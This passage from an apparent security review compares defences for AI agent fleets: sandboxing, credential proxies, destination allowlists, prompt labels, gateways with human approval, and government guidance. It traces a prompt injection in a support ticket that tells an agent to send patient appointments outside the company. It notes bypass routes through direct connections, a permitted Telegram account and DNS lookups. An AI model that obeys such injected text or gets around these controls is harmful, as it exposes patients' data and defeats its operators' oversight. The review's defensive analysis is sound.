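The design uses Kubernetes to run containers across many machines. It isolates them with gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between each container and the machine's real kernel, so an agent's commands don't reach the real kernel directly. Maiti says gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which hardly matters when the model takes at least half a second to reply. He also says reading files takes 20% to 40% longer, but he does not explain how he obtained these figures.

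Outside evidence supports sandboxing in general. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested attacks on four agent systems. None withstood all the attacks, and OpenClaw failed against every one. Correctly built sandboxes blocked every attack they were relevant to, while partial ones blocked only some.

The credential layer is a proxy that adds keys to the agent's requests, much as in Docker Sandboxes. Here it runs as a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod (a group of containers that share a network address). Kubernetes applies network rules to the whole pod, so the agent can connect directly to any destination the sidecar may use. Those direct requests wouldn't carry the company's key, but the agent could add a key belonging to someone outside the company. Running the proxy in its own pod and letting the agent connect only to that pod would prevent these direct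 connections.

The network layer gives each type of agent its own allowlist. Research and development agents may reach Anthropic, GitHub and the project-management service Linear. Operations agents may reach Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. Audit agents may reach Anthropic, the fleet's machines and Google's metadata service. Because that service can supply cloud credentials, allowing access to it partly defeats the purpose of the sidecar. The lists also omit Bedrock, which the fleet used to reach its models. Unless the company planned to change providers, the agents would have stopped working, which suggests that nobody had yet run them under these lists.

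Maiti reports two practical difficulties with the lists but doesn't say how often either came up. IP addresses change, which also causes trouble for coding agents' firewalls, and developers need temporary exceptions when an agent has to reach somewhere new. These exceptions should expire automatically, or the lists will keep growing.

In the prompt layer, the harness attaches the sender's identity, the channel and the time to each message, and the model is instructed to trust only those details. The harness also labels tool output and quoted messages as untrusted. The agent has five written rules, which include not treating quoted text as commands and asking the user when in doubt.

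Maiti considers this the most brittle layer because it works only if the model follows instructions. The rules are also in a file that OpenClaw lets the agent edit, so the company should make that file read-only. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should check the sender's user ID before a privileged command runs.

The text a harness puts around untrusted content can still affect whether an attack succeeds. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) tested one malicious skill with one model in three agent systems. The model always refused in one system, but the attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time in the other two. The researchers chose this combination because the results differed so much, so the usual difference is smaller. They concluded that warning labels on tool and memory content help the model recognise an attack.

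### One leak, followed to the exit

Suppose all four layers are in place, and an operations agent with access to the appointments database reads a support ticket from a stranger. The ticket contains a prompt injection with instructions to send a list of patients' appointments to an outside web address.

The label on the ticket may lead the model to ignore the instruction. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested such defences with 30 runs per setup. Without a defence, the agent tried to send the data in every run. A stricter system prompt reduced this to 67% of runs, and adding tags around untrusted text reduced it to 57%. The rates could be quite different for Claude in OpenClaw, but a company can't rely on this layer alone.

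If the model obeys, it queries the database. None of the four layers limits which records it may read, although Maiti lists database access among his six main risks and mentions remedies such as restricting rows and columns. gVisor permits the query because it is a normal operation. The sidecar wouldn't forward the results to an unlisted address, but the agent can try to bypass the sidecar and connect directly, since it doesn't need a company key to contact a stranger's server.

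The destination list then blocks the connection and logs the attempt. An allowlist also stopped every attempt in *Silent Egress*, which is the expected result whenever the attacker's server isn't on the list.

If the ticket names a Telegram account instead, the destination list permits the connection and the sidecar adds the company's credential. Only the prompt layer might then prevent the leak. To fix this, the proxy would have to check the recipient as well as the service and accept only the company's own chats.

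With the machines set up as they were in March 2026, even the leak to the unlisted address might have worked. A DNS filter blocks only the domains it classes as dangerous, so a new domain or a reputable hosting service could pass. The company didn't need Kubernetes to close this route, because a proxy with an allowlist also works with virtual machines.

The chance that a leak passes three layers is

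P(leak) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂),

where Fᵢ means that layer i fails, and each later term assumes that the earlier layers have already failed. Two text filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent. If the same wording fools both, they still miss 10%. A destination list fails for different reasons. It stops almost every direct connection to an unlisted address and none to a listed one, however persuasive the attacker's text is. Prompt labels are therefore most useful for the permitted destinations, and a second destination list would add little.

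### An evaluation by the builder

Maiti evaluated his own design by matching it against the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*. He claims in the abstract that it covers all eleven, and in the text that it covers nine. His table supports eight. Of the other three, he calls one outside the design's scope and one only partly covered, and the third was helpful behaviour that needed no defence.

These are judgments about how the layers should work. He reports no attacks on the protected agents and no count of blocked leaks. He says labels reduced obedience to injected instructions in testing, but gives no figures. He had no comparison group of agents without the controls and gives results from only one audit, so readers cannot tell how much the controls improved security.

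The duration is also unclear. Maiti describes 90 days of progressive hardening, but the dates he gives for the three machine images run from 3 February to 9 March, which is 34 days. The paper is dated March, and the end of that month is only 56 days after the first image.

The audit findings are more convincing than the claims about coverage, because a company has little to gain from falsely reporting that it found keys in its own shell files. The audit found ordinary weaknesses in a production fleet that a thief could have used without prompt injection. Maiti says he has released the configurations and audit tools as open source, so others could test the design.

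### Mediated access and human approval

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) proposes a stricter design for agents that administer Kubernetes clusters. The design assumes that an attacker already controls everything the agent does. Its seven technical layers largely overlap with Maiti's infrastructure controls, but it adds two important restrictions.

The agent has no network route to the API server, the program administrators use to change a cluster. The agent sends each tool call to a gateway, which checks the caller, the tool and the arguments. A separate tool server holds the cluster credentials and makes the change. This gateway can allow or block a particular action on GitHub, whereas Maiti's sidecar controls only whether a request may go to GitHub.

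The design also requires human approval for direct changes to production systems. The gateway holds the call and shows an engineer the requester, the exact arguments and a preview of the result. It ties the approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, and the approval expires. This avoids the mistake in Docker Sandboxes, where an approval remained valid after the destination changed. An agent can also propose a change as a pull request, which a person reviews before it takes effect.

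In the Telegram example, the company could put a messaging tool behind the gateway and permit only known recipients. It could also restrict the agent's connections to the gateway, the model provider and DNS. Any appointments the agent had read would still go to the model provider in the next prompt, a risk that Podala Narasimha acknowledges.

No published test covers any part of this design. Podala Narasimha reports no red-team attacks and no measurements of attack success rates or delays. He reasons through four attacks without running them and argues, for instance, that a log line containing a malicious instruction to shut down a service would have to get past three separate checks.

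His sample configurations, which he calls illustrative, would not provide all of that protection. One lets agents look up any DNS name instead of only those on the allowlist, so data could leak through lookups. Another is meant to make the API server refuse dangerous changes even if the gateway fails, but it applies only to accounts in the agents' part of the cluster. The tool servers, which make the changes in this design, have accounts elsewhere, so the rule needs to cover them too, as he says in another part of the paper.

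Podala Narasimha proposes a test that should reveal such gaps. For each control, engineers would switch off the layers above it and check whether it stops the harmful action on its own. He also wants to measure how many approvals people must give.

### The government guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and published its own MCP guidance in May.

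The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Using an agent to read patient records goes against that advice, however many layers of protection surround it. Maiti doesn't say which of the nine agents, if any, could query such records. The NSA contributed to the joint guidance, but its MCP guidance is less restrictive. There, the NSA advises organisations to keep health records, among other data, in a separate zone and explicitly control which tools can reach them, and it prefers local MCP servers for private data.

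The table compares the main recommendations with the two designs and with the evidence for each.

| Recommendation | Maiti's design | Podala Narasimha's design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering proxy for outbound traffic | Destination lists, still planned | Destination lists and a gateway | Tests of blocking in *Silent Egress* and of cost in *Permission Denied* |
| Zones by data classification | Lists follow the agent's job, not its data | Separates the agent that reads untrusted text from the one that plans | Invariant's GitHub leak shows the danger of mixing; no test of zones |
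| Sandboxing | Planned | Included | Attacks on four agent systems |
| Signed messages | Sender details from the harness | Encrypted connections that verify both programs | General security practice |
| Logging | Outbound connections and cloud administration | One trace from request to change | Logs showed Drift customers what thieves took |
| Scanning for MCP servers | Scans for keys instead | Registry of approved servers | Researchers found an open customer database |
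| Human approval | A written rule to ask when in doubt | The gateway holds the call | General practice; little evidence on how well people decide |

For outbound traffic, the NSA recommends a filtering proxy or DLP software that permits specific web addresses and access methods. This is stricter than the hostname list in either design. PixelLeak shows why that can matter, because the agents published their screenshots on a site they were allowed to use. The evidence for DLP is weaker, because text scanners would have missed the screenshots.

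The NSA advises signing MCP messages, with an expiry time and replay protection. This is sound where someone might alter or resend messages, but none of the leaks in the earlier cases depended on tampering or replay. The malicious Postmark server could have signed its messages correctly, and so could an agent acting on a prompt injection. Signatures would help more against one agent impersonating another, provided that code verifies them.

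The evidence for scanning is stronger, since researchers found thousands of MCP servers open to the internet. Those researchers could not scan internal networks, but the NSA recommends doing so, and comparing successive scans because servers may change ports.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents have no permission to write to logs. The Drift thefts give this advice some support, because the logs survived after the thieves deleted their query jobs. Support for the partners' advice to replace long-lived secrets with short-lived ones is more mixed, because bots used leaked Amazon keys within minutes, which could be before a short-lived secret expires.

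The joint guidance also says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Maiti's rule to ask when in doubt leaves that decision to the model, whereas Podala Narasimha's gateway applies a fixed policy. The guidance lists outbound network connections among the actions that may need a person's approval. Approving each connection would be impractical, given how often the agents in *Permission Denied* retried refused ones. A person could more manageably approve each new destination once, with an expiry date, and let the proxy handle the rest.
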